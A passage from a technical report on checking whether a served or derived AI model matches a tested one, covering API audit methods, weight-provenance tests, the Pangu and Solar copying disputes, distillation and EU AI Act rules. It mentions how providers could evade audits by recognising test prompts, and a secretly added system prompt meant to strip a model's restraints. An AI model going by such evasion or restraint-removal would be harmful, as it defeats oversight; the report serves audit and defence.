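where aᵢ and bᵢ are the averages for token i in the two periods and n is the number of tokens. They obtain a p-value by shuffling, as in Model Equality Testing. On TinyChange this reached an AUC of 0.92 with ten responses from each period, and it could detect a single step of ordinary fine-tuning. It did less well on LoRA, a method of fine-tuning that trains a small add-on and in these experiments changed the weights far less. Hourly checks would cost 14 cents a year. TinyChange contains no quantized copies, so it doesn't show how well the method detects those.

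In 2025 the researchers used this method to check 189 endpoints every hour for more than four months. To avoid false alarms, they reported a change only if S was above 1.0 and at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average. They suspected 37 changes, 34 of them in open-weight models, where the public weights might lead users to expect stability. They had no independent record of what the companies had done. When they asked about some of the earlier changes, xAI and Fireworks AI didn't reply. Lambda and Nebius AI declined to give details, though Nebius said it makes changes regularly.

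Chauvin and colleagues can't tell from the log probabilities whether a provider changed the weights or the infrastructure, though the pattern is occasionally a clue. On one endpoint, the probabilities stayed the same but the tokens attached to them changed, which suggests a change to the tokenizer. The main obstacle is access, since only 23% of the endpoints they could reach on OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers, returned log probabilities. A treaty could require developers to return them to the expert body.

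### Comparison with a trusted copy

The tests described so far compare a service with its own past behavior or with saved answers. Testers who have a working copy of the tested weights can instead generate as many reference answers as they like. In *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*, Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2025) send each of 100 ordinary user questions to the API once and to the trusted copy 100 times. They score each answer by the average logarithm of its tokens' ranks in the trusted copy's list of likely next tokens, so less likely wording scores higher.

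Next they work out where the API's answer falls among the 100 reference answers. If 37 of them have lower scores and none ties with it, its position is 0.37. If the API serves the same model, the positions for the 100 questions should be spread evenly between 0 and 1. Positions that bunch together suggest another model. The test measures the bunching by sorting the positions r₁ to rₙ and calculating

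ω² = 1/(12n) + Σᵢ ((2i − 1)/(2n) − rᵢ)²

which grows as the positions move away from an even spread. Because the API receives each question only once and the questions look like normal traffic, a provider would have difficulty recognising the test.

Zhu and colleagues assumed that a provider might use a substitute for only some requests, so they varied the share from none to all and averaged the test's power. The average was between 0.39 and 0.64 for 4-bit copies of three models, but only 0.05 for 8-bit copies of Gemma and Mistral, which false alarms alone would produce. The average rose to between 0.86 and 0.90 when they secretly added a system prompt designed to remove a model's restraints. A system prompt can make a service look like a different model even when the weights are the same, so the body has to give its copy the live service's prompt and settings before comparing the two.

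The researchers also used both tests to compare identical weights running on two types of GPU. At the 5% level, the rank test wrongly reported a difference in 6 to 9% of trials and Model Equality Testing in 8 to 14%. Formatting can cause much larger errors. Model Equality Testing reported a difference in every trial for one hosted copy of Mistral because the host left out a space at the start of each answer. After the researchers restored the space, the rate fell to 21%. The rank test reported a difference in 19% of trials before the space was restored.

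Most outsiders can use this method only on open-weight models, because it requires a copy of the model. The body could use it for K-3 if the developer had agreed to joint control of the stored weights. The reference answers would take at most 300,000 tokens, which is 6% of what K-3 could use on one of the 200 tasks.

### Inference verification and its tolerances

With a trusted copy of the model and some help from the provider, testers can check individual answers. Token-DiFR, a method from 2025, works because a computer's random choices follow from a starting number called the seed. If the provider reveals the seed or uses temperature zero, testers can use the copy to predict each token the service should have produced. An honest provider's output will occasionally differ from the copy's because of rounding, mostly where two tokens were nearly tied, so testers have to decide how much difference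 to accept.

The testers can set that tolerance by running the correct model on several types of hardware and counting the mismatches. Suppose, with invented figures, that the correct model's output differs from the copy's on 1% of tokens and a quantized substitute's differs on 3%. In 1,000 tokens, the testers would expect about 10 mismatches from the correct model and 30 from the substitute. If they reject a service at 19 mismatches or more, they will wrongly reject about 1% of services running the correct model and wrongly accept about 1% of substitutes, provided the mismatches are independent. A test with only 100 tokens would make far more errors, because the expected counts would be 1 and 3. The tolerance also has to cover all the hardware the provider actually uses. A provider that wants a looser tolerance has a reason to exaggerate how noisy its machines are, so the body should measure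 the noise itself.

TOPLOC, another method from 2025, requires the provider to attach a compact record of the calculation to its answers. It uses a locality-sensitive hash, which gives similar values for similar inputs, because rounding differences would change an ordinary hash. A verifier can then repeat the calculation and accept the record if it is close enough.

A zero-knowledge proof would need no such tolerance, because it proves mathematically that a particular model produced an answer, without revealing the weights. But Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues report that one such system takes several minutes per proof for a model with 13 billion parameters, and a frontier model may have a hundred times as many parameters.

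### Subtle substitution

Cai and colleagues tested the available software checks on a substitution that a provider might make to save money. They trained classifiers on thousands of answers to distinguish four models from their 8-bit copies, but the classifiers were right only 49% to 52% of the time, no better than chance. In earlier research, the same type of classifier was about 98% accurate at telling unrelated models apart. Models asked directly about their size or precision answered correctly less than 5% of the time. Model Equality Testing rarely detected 8-bit copies of smaller models. It did better with larger models, but its detection rate fell to the false-alarm rate when the 8-bit copy answered only a fifth of the requests.

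Researchers concluded in 2025 that no software-only method could reliably catch a provider determined to hide a model change. Later methods, border inputs and log-probability tracking, can detect much smaller changes, so that conclusion now looks too pessimistic about accidental or careless changes, though it still holds for deliberate ones. A provider who knows which prompts the testers use can ensure those prompts get the expected answers, and a more sensitive test doesn't prevent this. Ristea and Mavroudis suggest using some public prompts, so that others can repeat the check, and a secret set that changes over time. If the public prompts show no change but the secret ones do, the provider has probably adapted to the test.

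### Attested serving

Cai and colleagues regard secure hardware as the most robust method. The live service runs inside a trusted execution environment, and the hardware attests which weights and software the service has loaded. In the design that Ristea and Mavroudis describe, the service also signs each response with a key tied to that attestation. The body can then compare the attested hashes with those in its identity record. The result doesn't depend on the choice of prompts or on statistical tolerances, and a provider can't pass the check by imitating the tested model's answers.

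Besides reducing throughput, the technology slightly lengthened the wait for the first token in the H100 test by Cai and colleagues, from 65 to 71 milliseconds for a single request and from 68 to 79 with 64 requests at once. Persuading providers to adopt it is a bigger obstacle. They need suitable hardware, a way to manage the keys, serving software that outsiders can inspect, and an agreed way to publish or check the hashes of their models.

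An attestation covers only the responses that carry it. A developer could send the body signed responses from K-4 while giving some customers unsigned responses from another model. The body should therefore check responses that ordinary customers have received. If 5% of them lacked a valid signature, a random sample of 60 would have a 95% chance of including at least one. The hardware also has to measure the filters and the system prompt along with the weights.

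### What a pass or a failure proves

The probability of a substitution after a test depends on the test's power, its false-alarm rate and how likely a substitution was beforehand. Suppose the body sees a 10% chance that a provider has replaced the tested model with a 4-bit copy, and it uses a test with 77% power and a 5% false-alarm rate. If the service passes, the chance of a substitution falls to about 3%. If it fails, the chance rises to 63%, which is too low for a serious accusation. A second, independent failure would raise it to 96%. Two failures are not independent if both result from the same missing space or unusual processor, so the body should repeat the test with a different method.

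Suppose there is a 10% chance that the provider used an 8-bit copy, which the test detects only 5% of the time. A pass leaves that chance at 10%. Every claim that a service is "the same" should therefore name the changes the test could have detected.

In the table, confidence in "different" means confidence that something in the weights or configuration has changed. Of these methods, only the capability test measures how much the change affects a dangerous capability.

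| Method | What the testers need | Support for "different" | Support for "same" |
|---|---|---|---|
| system_fingerprint | Customer account | Almost none, since the codes vary all the time | Weak, and dependent on the provider's labels |
| Capability score on 200 tasks | Customer account | Good for gaps of about 14 points or more | Very weak |
| Model Equality Testing | Customer account and saved answers | Strong after repeated failures | Moderate against 4-bit copies or another model, almost none against many 8-bit copies |
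| Border inputs | Customer account and saved answers | Strong if the shift lasts for days | Moderate, if the provider doesn't recognise the prompts |
| Log-probability tracking | API that returns probabilities, and saved values | Strong, even for very small changes | Moderate to good, on the same condition |
| Rank-based uniformity test | Trusted copy of the weights | Strong after repeated failures, if the settings match | Moderate against 4-bit copies, almost none against many 8-bit copies |
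| Replay with a known seed | Trusted copy and the provider's seed | Strong once mismatches exceed the measured noise | Strong for the answers checked, within the tolerance |
| Attested serving | Provider's cooperation and secure hardware | Near certain that the measured files differ | Very strong for signed responses, if the hardware is sound |

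## Tracing fine-tuned and distilled models to their source

Suppose somebody obtains K-3's weights, trains them for another week on medical records and offers the result under a new name. The file hashes and the output tests used to check a served model would both correctly show that this is a different model. But it may still have most of K-3's hacking ability, so the body also has to check whether it descends from K-3. That requires tests that can still identify a model after somebody has changed it.

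A derived model can inherit its source's weights, as in fine-tuning, merging and compression, or learn only from the source's answers, as in distillation. Inherited weights are fairly easy to prove if the body can examine both models, but distillation is much harder to prove.

### Comparing two sets of weights

The simplest comparison lists the corresponding weights of two models as vectors a and b and calculates their cosine similarity:

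cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

The result is 1 if the vectors point in the same direction and close to 0 if they are unrelated and their values scatter around zero. Fine-tuning usually changes each weight only slightly, so comparing a fine-tuned copy with its source gives a result close to 1.

A high score doesn't prove copying, however. *DOCS* (Min and Wang, 2025) compares weight matrices using the distribution of cosine similarities between their vectors. It found that neighbouring layers within a single model often have very similar weights, even though neither was copied from the other.

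A low score can also mislead. If a developer has disguised a copy by reordering its internal units, comparing weights by position will show almost no similarity. The tester can instead compare the models' internal activity by feeding both models the same texts and recording the activations in a layer. For each model, the tester makes a table showing how similar the activations are for every pair of texts, then measures how well the two tables agree. Reordering the units doesn't affect the tables, because they contain only relations between texts. REEF, a fingerprinting method from 2025, uses a measure of this kind called centred kernel alignment. But models trained separately on similar text may also organise it similarly, so the tester still needs to know what score unrelated models would get.

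### A p-value for independent training

*Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) presents a way to calculate that baseline from the two models alone. The null hypothesis is that the two models' weights are statistically independent, which is true if each model's training started from its own random draw of weights. Models can be independent in this sense even if they have the same architecture, training data and training method.

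Their main test works as follows:

1. For one layer, the tester calculates the cosine similarity between every hidden unit of the first model and every hidden unit of the second.
2. The tester pairs the units so that the total similarity is as high as possible.
3. If one model is a fine-tuned copy of the other, unit 1 will usually pair with unit 1, unit 2 with unit 2, and so on. If the models are independent, the pairing is a random shuffle, because the numbering of the units was arbitrary from the start.
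4. The tester measures the agreement with r = 1 − 6Σdᵢ² / (h(h² − 1)), where h is the number of units and dᵢ is the difference between the positions of the two units in pair i. This is Spearman's rank correlation, which converts to a p-value.
5. The tester combines the p-values p₁ to p_L from the L layers by calculating −2Σ ln pₗ. Under the null hypothesis, this total follows a chi-squared distribution with 2L degrees of freedom.

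If a layer has four units and the first two have swapped places, Σdᵢ² is 2 and r is 0.8, which could easily be chance. A real layer has thousands of units, so even modest agreement is overwhelming evidence against chance.

Two independent models will give a p-value below 0.05 in exactly 5% of comparisons, whatever data their developers used. This requires an assumption about how one of the models was trained (roughly, that the training method treated all units in a layer alike), but none about the other. A treaty body could therefore rely on what it knows about K-3's training without trusting the firm that made the suspect model. If it compared K-3 with 500 unrelated models at the 5% level, it would expect 25 false matches, so it should set a much stricter level, such as one in a million.

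Zhu and colleagues tested all 210 pairs of 21 public models with the same architecture and correctly identified the 69 related pairs. The p-values for the related pairs were smaller than the computer could represent, below about 10⁻³⁰⁷. One of the derivatives, a mathematics model called Llemma, had received further training on 750 billion tokens, more than a third of the amount used to train its source, Llama 2. The test also linked Miqu-70B, a leaked model from the French company Mistral, to Llama 2-70B.

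To see whether similar training alone could cause a false match, the researchers trained two models on the same data with the same method but different starting weights and data order. They compared the models at four points in training, up to 18 billion tokens, using five measures of similarity. Four of the measures yield something like a p-value, which gave 16 values in total. Only one was below 0.05, about as many as chance alone would produce.

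This first test fails if someone reorders the units, so the researchers designed a second one. Each hidden unit in these models multiplies two signals, "gate" and "up", and anyone who reorders the units has to move both signals together or the model breaks. The second test matches the units of one model to those of the other, once by their gate signals and once by their up signals, then checks whether the two matchings agree. It has no mathematical guarantee, but on 141 pairs of independent models its results were spread about as evenly as true p-values, and on every related pair the result was practically zero. It still detected that the models were related when the researchers replaced any one of 32 layer components with a new one trained from scratch. The researchers acknowledge that they can't list every possible way to disguise a model's origin.

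The second test also works on parts of models, even when the architectures differ. Meta made Llama 3.2-3B by cutting down Llama 3.1-8B, and the test identified which layers Meta had probably kept.

Neither test can distinguish a parent from a sibling. If K-3 and K-4 are related, K-4 may descend from K-3, or both may descend separately from K-base, the checkpoint that the developer named as K-3's parent. The body could at least check that K-3 and K-base are related, which is an unchecked entry in the identity record. It would need dated checkpoints to establish the order of descent.

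### Huawei's Pangu Pro MoE and Alibaba's Qwen

Public accusations of copying have so far relied on weaker measures than these. Huawei released Pangu Pro MoE for anyone to download on 30 June 2025, according to Yicai Global's *Huawei Refutes Plagiarism Accusations Against Pangu LLM*. On 4 July an account called HonestAGI posted a paper on GitHub alleging "extraordinary correlation" between this model and Alibaba's Qwen-2.5 14B. The paper's unnamed author claimed to be a Korean student at the University of Costa Rica. On the Chinese business site TMTPost, zhangxinyue (2025) reported a correlation of 0.927 between the two models' attention parameter distributions.

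Attention parameters control which earlier words a model uses when it processes the current one. HonestAGI's measure summarized the spread of these parameters in each layer and compared how it changed from the first layer to the last. This leaves only a few dozen numbers per model, and numbers that follow a trend correlate easily. If the spread over four layers is 1, 2, 3, 4 in one model and 1, 2, 3, 5 in another, the correlation is 0.98 simply because both sets of numbers rise. Two developers who use similar designs and training methods could therefore get similar trends without their models sharing any weights. Interpreting a score of 0.927 requires knowing how often independent models of similar design score that high.

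HonestAGI also pointed to a line in Huawei's published code that reads "Copyright 2024 The Qwen team, Alibaba Group". This is good evidence that Huawei used some of Alibaba's open-source code, but little evidence that it used Alibaba's weights, because a company can run its own weights with another company's code.

Huawei's Noah's Ark Lab denied the claim on 5 July. The lab said that it had not built the model by further training another company's model, that the architecture contained key innovations, and that this was the first large-scale model built entirely on Huawei's Ascend chips (Reuters, *Huawei's AI lab denies that one of its Pangu models copied Alibaba's*, 2025). Yicai Global reported that the lab also said it had followed the relevant standards in referencing open-source code.

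The first statement is a direct denial, but the other two don't strongly support it. Huawei could have continued training Qwen's weights on Ascend chips. A new architecture can also contain old weights. Zhu and colleagues compared Mistral-7B with StripedHyena-Nous-7B, a model with a partly different design, and found that the two probably shared their embedding layer and some attention matrices.

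HonestAGI later deleted its analysis from GitHub, though an archived copy survives, according to The Decoder. The South China Morning Post's *Huawei defends AI models as home-grown after whistle-blowers raise red flags* covered both the allegations and Huawei's defence, and disclosed that Alibaba owns the newspaper. The claim is unproven on this evidence. Both companies have published their weights, so anyone could test the claim with a method that has a known false-alarm rate, preferably one that compares individual layers.

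### Upstage's Solar Open and Zhipu's GLM

The Solar dispute made more progress because the accuser checked his own measure. On 1 January 2026 Seok-hyun Ko, head of the South Korean startup Sionic AI, alleged on GitHub that Upstage had derived Solar Open 100B from Zhipu's GLM-4.5-Air. His evidence was a cosine similarity of 0.99 between the two models' LayerNorm weights, which rescale the signals inside each layer. The accusation was serious because the South Korean government had selected Solar Open for a project to build an independent national model, and was due to eliminate one of the project's five teams that month.

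Upstage's chief executive, Sung Hoon Kim, replied the next day at a briefing for about 70 people from industry and government, Digital Today reported. He called the similarity a statistical illusion, since LayerNorm weights look alike in most language models. He was right about this, because LayerNorm weights usually start at 1 and stay positive, so any two sets of them point in roughly the same direction. For example, the vectors (0.9, 1.0, 1.1) and (1.1, 1.0, 0.9) have exactly opposite patterns but a cosine similarity of 0.99. Subtracting each vector's average first, which gives the Pearson correlation, produces −1.

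Sionic AI later repeated its analysis with this correction in *Solar-GLM Derivation Analysis Revisited*, and the correlation between Solar and GLM fell to about 0.01. The company also added two comparisons. INTELLECT-3, which its developer openly fine-tuned from GLM-4.5-Air, has a correlation of about 1.0 with GLM. Microsoft's independently developed Phi-3.5-MoE has a correlation of 0.02 with both GLM and Solar.

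| Pair | Known relationship | Cosine similarity | Pearson correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solar and GLM | Disputed | 0.95 | 0.01 |
| GLM and INTELLECT-3 | Fine-tuned copy | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Phi and Solar | Independent | 0.99 | 0.02 |
| Phi and GLM | Independent | 0.99 | 0.02 |

The cosine similarity between Solar and GLM averages 0.95 and reaches 0.99 in the most similar layer. Phi, a model nobody suspected, had a similarity as high as the one cited in the original accusation.

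The match between GLM and INTELLECT-3 would be weaker evidence if the developer had frozen the LayerNorm weights during fine-tuning. Sionic AI found that over 90% of these weights had changed in the first three layers, though by tiny amounts, while under 10% had changed in most later layers. It also compared every layer of Solar with every layer of GLM, in case Upstage had reordered the layers, and again found no link.

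This is good evidence against ordinary fine-tuning from GLM, but Sionic AI doesn't treat it as proof of independence. The weights it compared are less than 0.0002% of a 100-billion-parameter model. Kim put the share of LayerNorm weights at 0.0004%, which is consistent with Sionic AI's figure if he counted both LayerNorms in each layer and Sionic AI counted one. He then argued that the other 99.9996% of Solar was completely different from other models. That doesn't follow, because comparing LayerNorm weights gives no information about the rest.

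Kim also reported that Solar's tokenizer has 196,000 entries and the other model's about 150,000, with some 80,000 in common. He gave the overlap as 41%, which is a share of Solar's larger vocabulary. The shared entries make up about 53% of the other model's vocabulary. Both figures are below the more than 70% he gave for tokenizers of the same family. This evidence is weaker than evidence from the weights, however, because a developer can replace the tokenizer of a model it has copied.

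Upstage's most useful evidence was its training record, including logs and checkpoints. A model that starts from random weights initially gives each of its 196,000 tokens a probability of about 1 in 196,000, so its average loss, the number that training reduces, starts near ln(196,000), or 12.2. The loss starts much lower if the model uses another model's trained weights and tokenizer. If it uses those weights with a new tokenizer, the loss may also start high but should then fall unusually fast. The early checkpoints are the best to compare with the suspected source, because any inherited weights would have changed least by then.

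A company could fabricate a log, and showing checkpoints at a briefing doesn't let outsiders test them. A treaty body should ask for the files and repeat the training between a few adjacent checkpoints. It should also start by trying its measure on one pair of models known to be related and several known to be independent, which Sionic AI did only afterwards.

### Comparing answers with control models

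If the suspect model is available only through an API, the body has to work from its answers. Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena (2025), in *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models*, start from the observation that a fine-tuned model usually still predicts many of the same words as its parent. They send T random prompts to the suspect model g and the possible parent f and calculate how often the first token of the answer is the same:

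μ = (number of prompts with the same first token) / T

No fixed value of μ proves descent, so the test also measures how often the suspect agrees with control models known not to be its parents. For each control, the null hypothesis is that the suspect agrees with the possible parent no more often than with that control. The test reports descent only if it rejects this hypothesis for every control after correcting for multiple comparisons.

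In an invented example, a suspect model agrees with K-3 on 46% of 3,000 prompts and with the closest control on 40%. The difference is about 4.7 standard errors, so the choice of prompts is very unlikely to explain it.

The researchers tested the method on two collections of public models. One had 100 derivatives of 10 base models, with 1 to 4 billion parameters each, and the other had 383 derivatives of smaller base models. In the table, precision is the share of reported links that were real, and recall is the share of real links that the test found.

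| Prompts | Larger models: precision | Larger models: recall | Smaller models: precision | Smaller models: recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 100% | 81% | 95% | 56% |
| 1,000 | 99% | 86% | 94% | 68% |
| 2,000 | 98% | 89% | 92% | 77% |

With 3,000 prompts, precision was 90 to 95% and recall was 80 to 90%. Choosing the prompts on which the known models disagreed most gave similar results with 500.

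Using more prompts revealed more real links but also produced more false ones. Nikolić and colleagues explain that a larger sample detects weaker similarities, some of which come from similar training data rather than descent. The 5% significance level limits only the chance that an unlucky set of prompts makes two models look more alike than they are, so it doesn't limit these errors. At 90% precision, one accusation in ten is false, which is too many for a tribunal that has no other evidence.

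The choice of controls matters even more. With four controls picked at random, precision fell to 55% for the larger models and below 10% for the smaller ones, which included specialised models for fields such as medicine. If the suspect model writes code and none of the controls do, any other coding model will look like its parent. To test a model suspected of inheriting K-3's hacking ability, the body would need controls that are also good at hacking, which their developers might not want to provide.

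Other research confirms that similar answers are an unreliable guide. Zhu and colleagues found that the predictions of CodeLlama, which is derived from Llama 2, differed more from Llama 2's than those of two independent models did, Meta's original LLaMA and Amber. The method also worked only on models of up to 4 billion parameters in testing, and it may not work on frontier models, which are far larger.

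A newer method, *Stemma* (2026), also needs only text from the suspect, but requires the source model's scores for each possible next token. The body could get these scores for K-3 because it can run the stored weights. *Stemma* aims to recognise a source even when the suspect runs in a different configuration. Like Nikolić and colleagues, however, it assumes that the provider doesn't know the specific prompts and isn't trying to evade detection.

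### Traces of the order of training data

*Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) avoids the problem of similar training data by testing for traces of the order in which a model saw its training text. Developers normally shuffle the text at random, so unrelated models would share an order only by chance. Language models remember text they saw late in training slightly better than text they saw early. A model that descends from K-3 should therefore predict passages slightly better the later K-3 saw them. An independent model shouldn't show this pattern, even if it learned from the same passages in another order.

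The null hypothesis is that the suspect model is independent of the source's randomised training run. The tester takes passages x₁ to xₙ from the source's training data and finds the probability P(xᵢ) that the suspect assigns to each. The tester also finds P₀(xᵢ), the probability under an unrelated reference model, to correct for some passages being easier to predict than others. The tester then calculates the rank correlation between log(P(xᵢ)/P₀(xᵢ)) and the position of xᵢ in the training order. As in the independence tests, the p-value is exact.

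The correlations are small, usually between 0.001 and 0.1, so the test needs a lot of text. To reach a p-value of 10⁻⁸, a tester needs about 3,100 passages if the correlation is 0.1 and about 310,000 if it is 0.01. At 64 tokens per passage, that is roughly 200,000 and 20 million tokens.

The researchers tested the method on 41 fine-tuned versions of two open model families, Pythia and OLMo. They used 100,000 tokens for each Pythia derivative and 5 million for each OLMo derivative, and obtained p-values of about 10⁻⁸ or less in all but six cases. Three of the Pythia derivatives gave p-values above 10⁻⁵, but their makers had hidden the models' origin only by making them much worse at predicting ordinary text. The method still works when an API returns only words and the tester has to estimate the probabilities, though the results are somewhat weaker.

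The test also exposed an apparent error in the documentation of pythia-2.8b-deduped, a model that researchers often use to study training. Its developers say they trained it on a version of the data without duplicates, but the test suggests, with a p-value of 10⁻⁶⁰, that they used the version with duplicates.

To use this method, the body needs the training data in its original order. Developers may refuse to disclose it for commercial or copyright reasons, but Kuditipudi and colleagues suggest that they could disclose only part of it, such as the order of the Wikipedia articles. The order must also be recorded before the dispute starts. Otherwise, a developer could sort passages by the probability the suspect model assigns to them, present the result as its training order and appear to prove that any model descends from its own. A time-stamped hash of the order, deposited when training ends,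 would prevent this.

### Evidence of distillation

In distillation, the new model (the student) never receives the weights of its source (the teacher). The student's weights start from random numbers or from some third model, so comparing them with the teacher's weights reveals no link. Zhu and colleagues count a distilled model as independent of its teacher. They did find a link between GPT-2 and DistilGPT2, but DistilGPT2's makers had started it from some of GPT-2's weights.

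Weight tests can point to the wrong source. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released six smaller models that it had made by training existing Qwen and Llama models on answers from its reasoning model R1. A weight test would link each of the six to Qwen or Llama, although much of their reasoning ability came from R1.

A student model may share phrases its teacher often uses, its unusual mistakes or its style of refusal, and may predict the same next words as the teacher more often than other models do. These similarities are some evidence of distillation, but they can all have innocent explanations. Users post chatbot answers on the web, where other developers collect them as training data without contacting the teacher's provider. Two models may also have learned from the same third model.

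A provider can prepare for this by watermarking its model's answers. Student models can learn to reproduce a watermark, but Zhu and colleagues cite research showing that it doesn't reliably survive further fine-tuning. The training-order test might help in principle, because text written by a model carries a faint trace of that model's training order. But when they didn't retrain the source model, Kuditipudi and colleagues needed several hundred thousand tokens of the source model's own text to detect this trace. The derivatives they tested were fine-tuned models, not distilled students, so whether the trace survives distillation is an open question.

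The best evidence of a model's source is therefore usually in records. In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude in order to train their own models. Anthropic said it traced the accounts through IP addresses and request metadata. In the same month OpenAI told a US House committee that DeepSeek was still trying to distil American models.

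Logs like these can show who asked what and how often, but not what happened to the answers. An accused company could say that it used the answers to compare products, or that a reseller opened the accounts. To check these claims, a tribunal would need the company's training data, or at least a hash of it from before the dispute. It would also need the accuser's logs, not just a summary, since the accuser has a commercial interest in the outcome.

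K-3's logs should be easier to examine than Claude's. The developer never released K-3, so only people with access to the checkpoint could have collected its answers. They might be identifiable from a short access log, unless someone had copied the weights and run them elsewhere.

### Abilities of derived models

Even when a derivative's source model is known for certain, that is weak evidence of how capable the derivative is. DeepSeek's results from January 2025, now mainly of historical interest, show how much the outcome of distillation depends on the student model. All the students in the table learned from the same teacher. AIME 2024 is a mathematics competition, LiveCodeBench tests programming, and GPQA Diamond is the science test that Epoch AI used to compare hosting companies.

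| Model | AIME 2024 | GPQA Diamond | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1, the teacher (671 billion parameters) | 79.8% | 71.5% | 65.9% |
| Llama student, 70 billion | 70.0% | 65.2% | 57.5% |
| Qwen student, 32 billion | 72.6% | 62.1% | 57.2% |
| Qwen student, 14 billion | 69.7% | 59.1% | 53.1% |
| Llama student, 8 billion | 50.4% | 49.0% | 39.6% |
| Qwen student, 7 billion | 55.5% | 49.1% | 37.6% |
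| Qwen student, 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 33.8% | 16.9% |

The 32-billion-parameter student kept 91% of R1's mathematics score with about a twentieth of the parameters, while the smallest student kept 36%. On GPQA, where guessing yields 25%, the smallest student scored less than 9 points above chance and R1 more than 46 points above it. If a treaty had set a threshold of 50% on AIME, five of the six students would have crossed it, one by less than half a point. Three would have crossed the same threshold on GPQA.

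The model a student starts from also matters. DeepSeek trained the same 32-billion-parameter Qwen model by large-scale reinforcement learning, without R1's answers, and it scored 47.0% on AIME, 26 points below the distilled version. In May 2025 DeepSeek distilled an updated R1 into a newer Qwen model with 8 billion parameters. This student scored 86.0% on AIME 2024, 10 points above Qwen's own version of the model and about 5 below the teacher. On GPQA it scored 61.1%, slightly below Qwen's version and far below the teacher's 81.0%. Distillation brought a large gain in mathematics and none in science questions, which suggests that the abilities a student acquires depend on which of the teacher's answers its developer uses. A student might acquire a lot of K-3's hacking ability from records of successful attacks but very little from its general conversation.

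A derivative can also be more capable than its source. The 7-billion-parameter version of Llemma, the mathematics model that the weight test linked to Llama 2 with near certainty, scored 18% on a test of competition mathematics. Llama 2 of the same size scored about 3%.

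## What existing rules count as the same model

Whether the law should treat Llemma and Llama 2 as one model depends on why the question arises. Existing rules mostly use the answer to decide who must file documents and when a company must repeat a safety assessment, so they may not suit a capability finding.

### The EU's lifecycle test

The EU's AI Act imposes duties on providers of general-purpose AI models but doesn't define when one model becomes another. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), a model's lifecycle begins with its large pre-training run, and anything the provider later does to the model, or has someone else do, continues that lifecycle "rather than giving rise to new models". Lawyers usually cite this passage as paragraph 22, though some copies number it 23.

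If the developer made both K-3 and K-4 from K-base, they are the same model under this test, despite their different names and 17-point score difference. The developer's own quantized, merged or distilled versions probably count as the same model too, because the Commission cites those techniques as reasons to interpret "model" broadly. A distilled model that had a large pre-training run of its own is harder to classify.

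A test result for an old version doesn't automatically cover a new one, even when both count as the same model. Providers of the most advanced models, which the Act calls models "with systemic risk", must keep assessing the risks throughout the model's life. The lifecycle test therefore extends this duty to K-4, but K-3's score still applies only to K-3.

Under the Commission's draft of April 2025, a model would have counted as new if its own developer changed it using more than a third of the original training compute (the amount of calculation used in training), according to Mason Hayes & Curran's *EU Commission Consultation on Draft General Purpose AI Guidelines*. The final text applies the compute threshold only to other firms, according to Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025).

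The final rule handles heavy post-training badly. A developer could spend as much compute on reinforcement learning as it spent on pre-training, greatly increase the model's abilities, and still have the same model under the rule. The rule also affects deadlines, because providers have until 2 August 2027 to bring models released before 2 August 2025 into compliance, and the Commission applies this date to such models throughout their lives. A company can therefore keep the later deadline by improving an old base model instead of pre-training a new one.

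The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. But the Commission bases its enforcement on them, and since 2 August 2026 it has been able to fine providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission's AI Office has mostly relied on technical discussions with companies and expects to use formal powers when these discussions fail, according to CADE's *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act*.

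It is somewhat unclear whether a newer version of the guidelines exists. Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026) dates them to both 18 July 2026 and 28 April 2026. The European Commission's official download page, *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025), gives 18 July 2025 and listed no revision in May 2026. The July 2026 date is probably an error for July 2025. A revision may still come, since LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) lists a review of the Act's compute thresholds among the Commission's priorities for 2026.

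### The one-third criterion for other firms

A firm that modifies another firm's model becomes the provider of the modified version only if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission's indicative criterion is whether the modification used more than a third of the original model's training compute, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP).

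For many language models, training compute is roughly

C ≈ 6 × P × D

where P is the number of parameters (weights) and D the number of training tokens. A model with 500 billion parameters, trained on 10 trillion tokens, would have used about 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP. A firm that modifies it becomes a provider if it uses more than 10²⁵ FLOP, which would mean training the whole model on another 3.3 trillion tokens. Few firms do this, and the Commission acknowledges that few modifications currently meet the criterion.

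If a modifier doesn't know the original figure and can't estimate it, the Commission substitutes a third of a fixed threshold. The threshold is 10²⁵ FLOP for models with systemic risk and 10²³ FLOP for other general-purpose models, so the substitutes are about 3.3 × 10²⁴ and 3.3 × 10²² FLOP. A firm that uses 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP to modify the 500-billion-parameter model counts as its provider only if it doesn't know the original figure and can't estimate it.

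Anyone who modifies a model enough to become the provider of a new one has to document only their own changes and new training data, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. But if the original model had systemic risk, the Commission presumes that the modified one does too, and the modifier takes on the risk-assessment duties. It can be unclear who counts as the modifier when a customer fine-tunes a model through the developer's API. The Commission considers control over the weights an important factor, which suggests that the developer may be responsible for the result.

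The criterion can miss dangerous changes, such as removing refusal training or adding a narrow skill, because they can take far less than a third of the original compute. The general principle about significant changes could still apply, since the one-third figure is only indicative, but a modifier who relied on the figure would have a reasonable defence. The criterion can also miss the combined effect of several firms modifying a model in turn. If three firms each added 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP to the model in the example, they would together have added compute equal to 90% of the original, but none would have reached the one-third threshold.

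Distillation fits the criterion even less well. Suppose a firm trains a model with 32 billion parameters on 10 billion tokens of K-3's answers. The training takes about 1.9 × 10²¹ FLOP, roughly a five-thousandth of the 10²⁵ in the example. In deciding whether a model has systemic risk, the Commission also counts the compute used to generate private training data, including discarded answers, but not the compute used to train the teacher. The model the firm modified is the one its student started from, not K-3.

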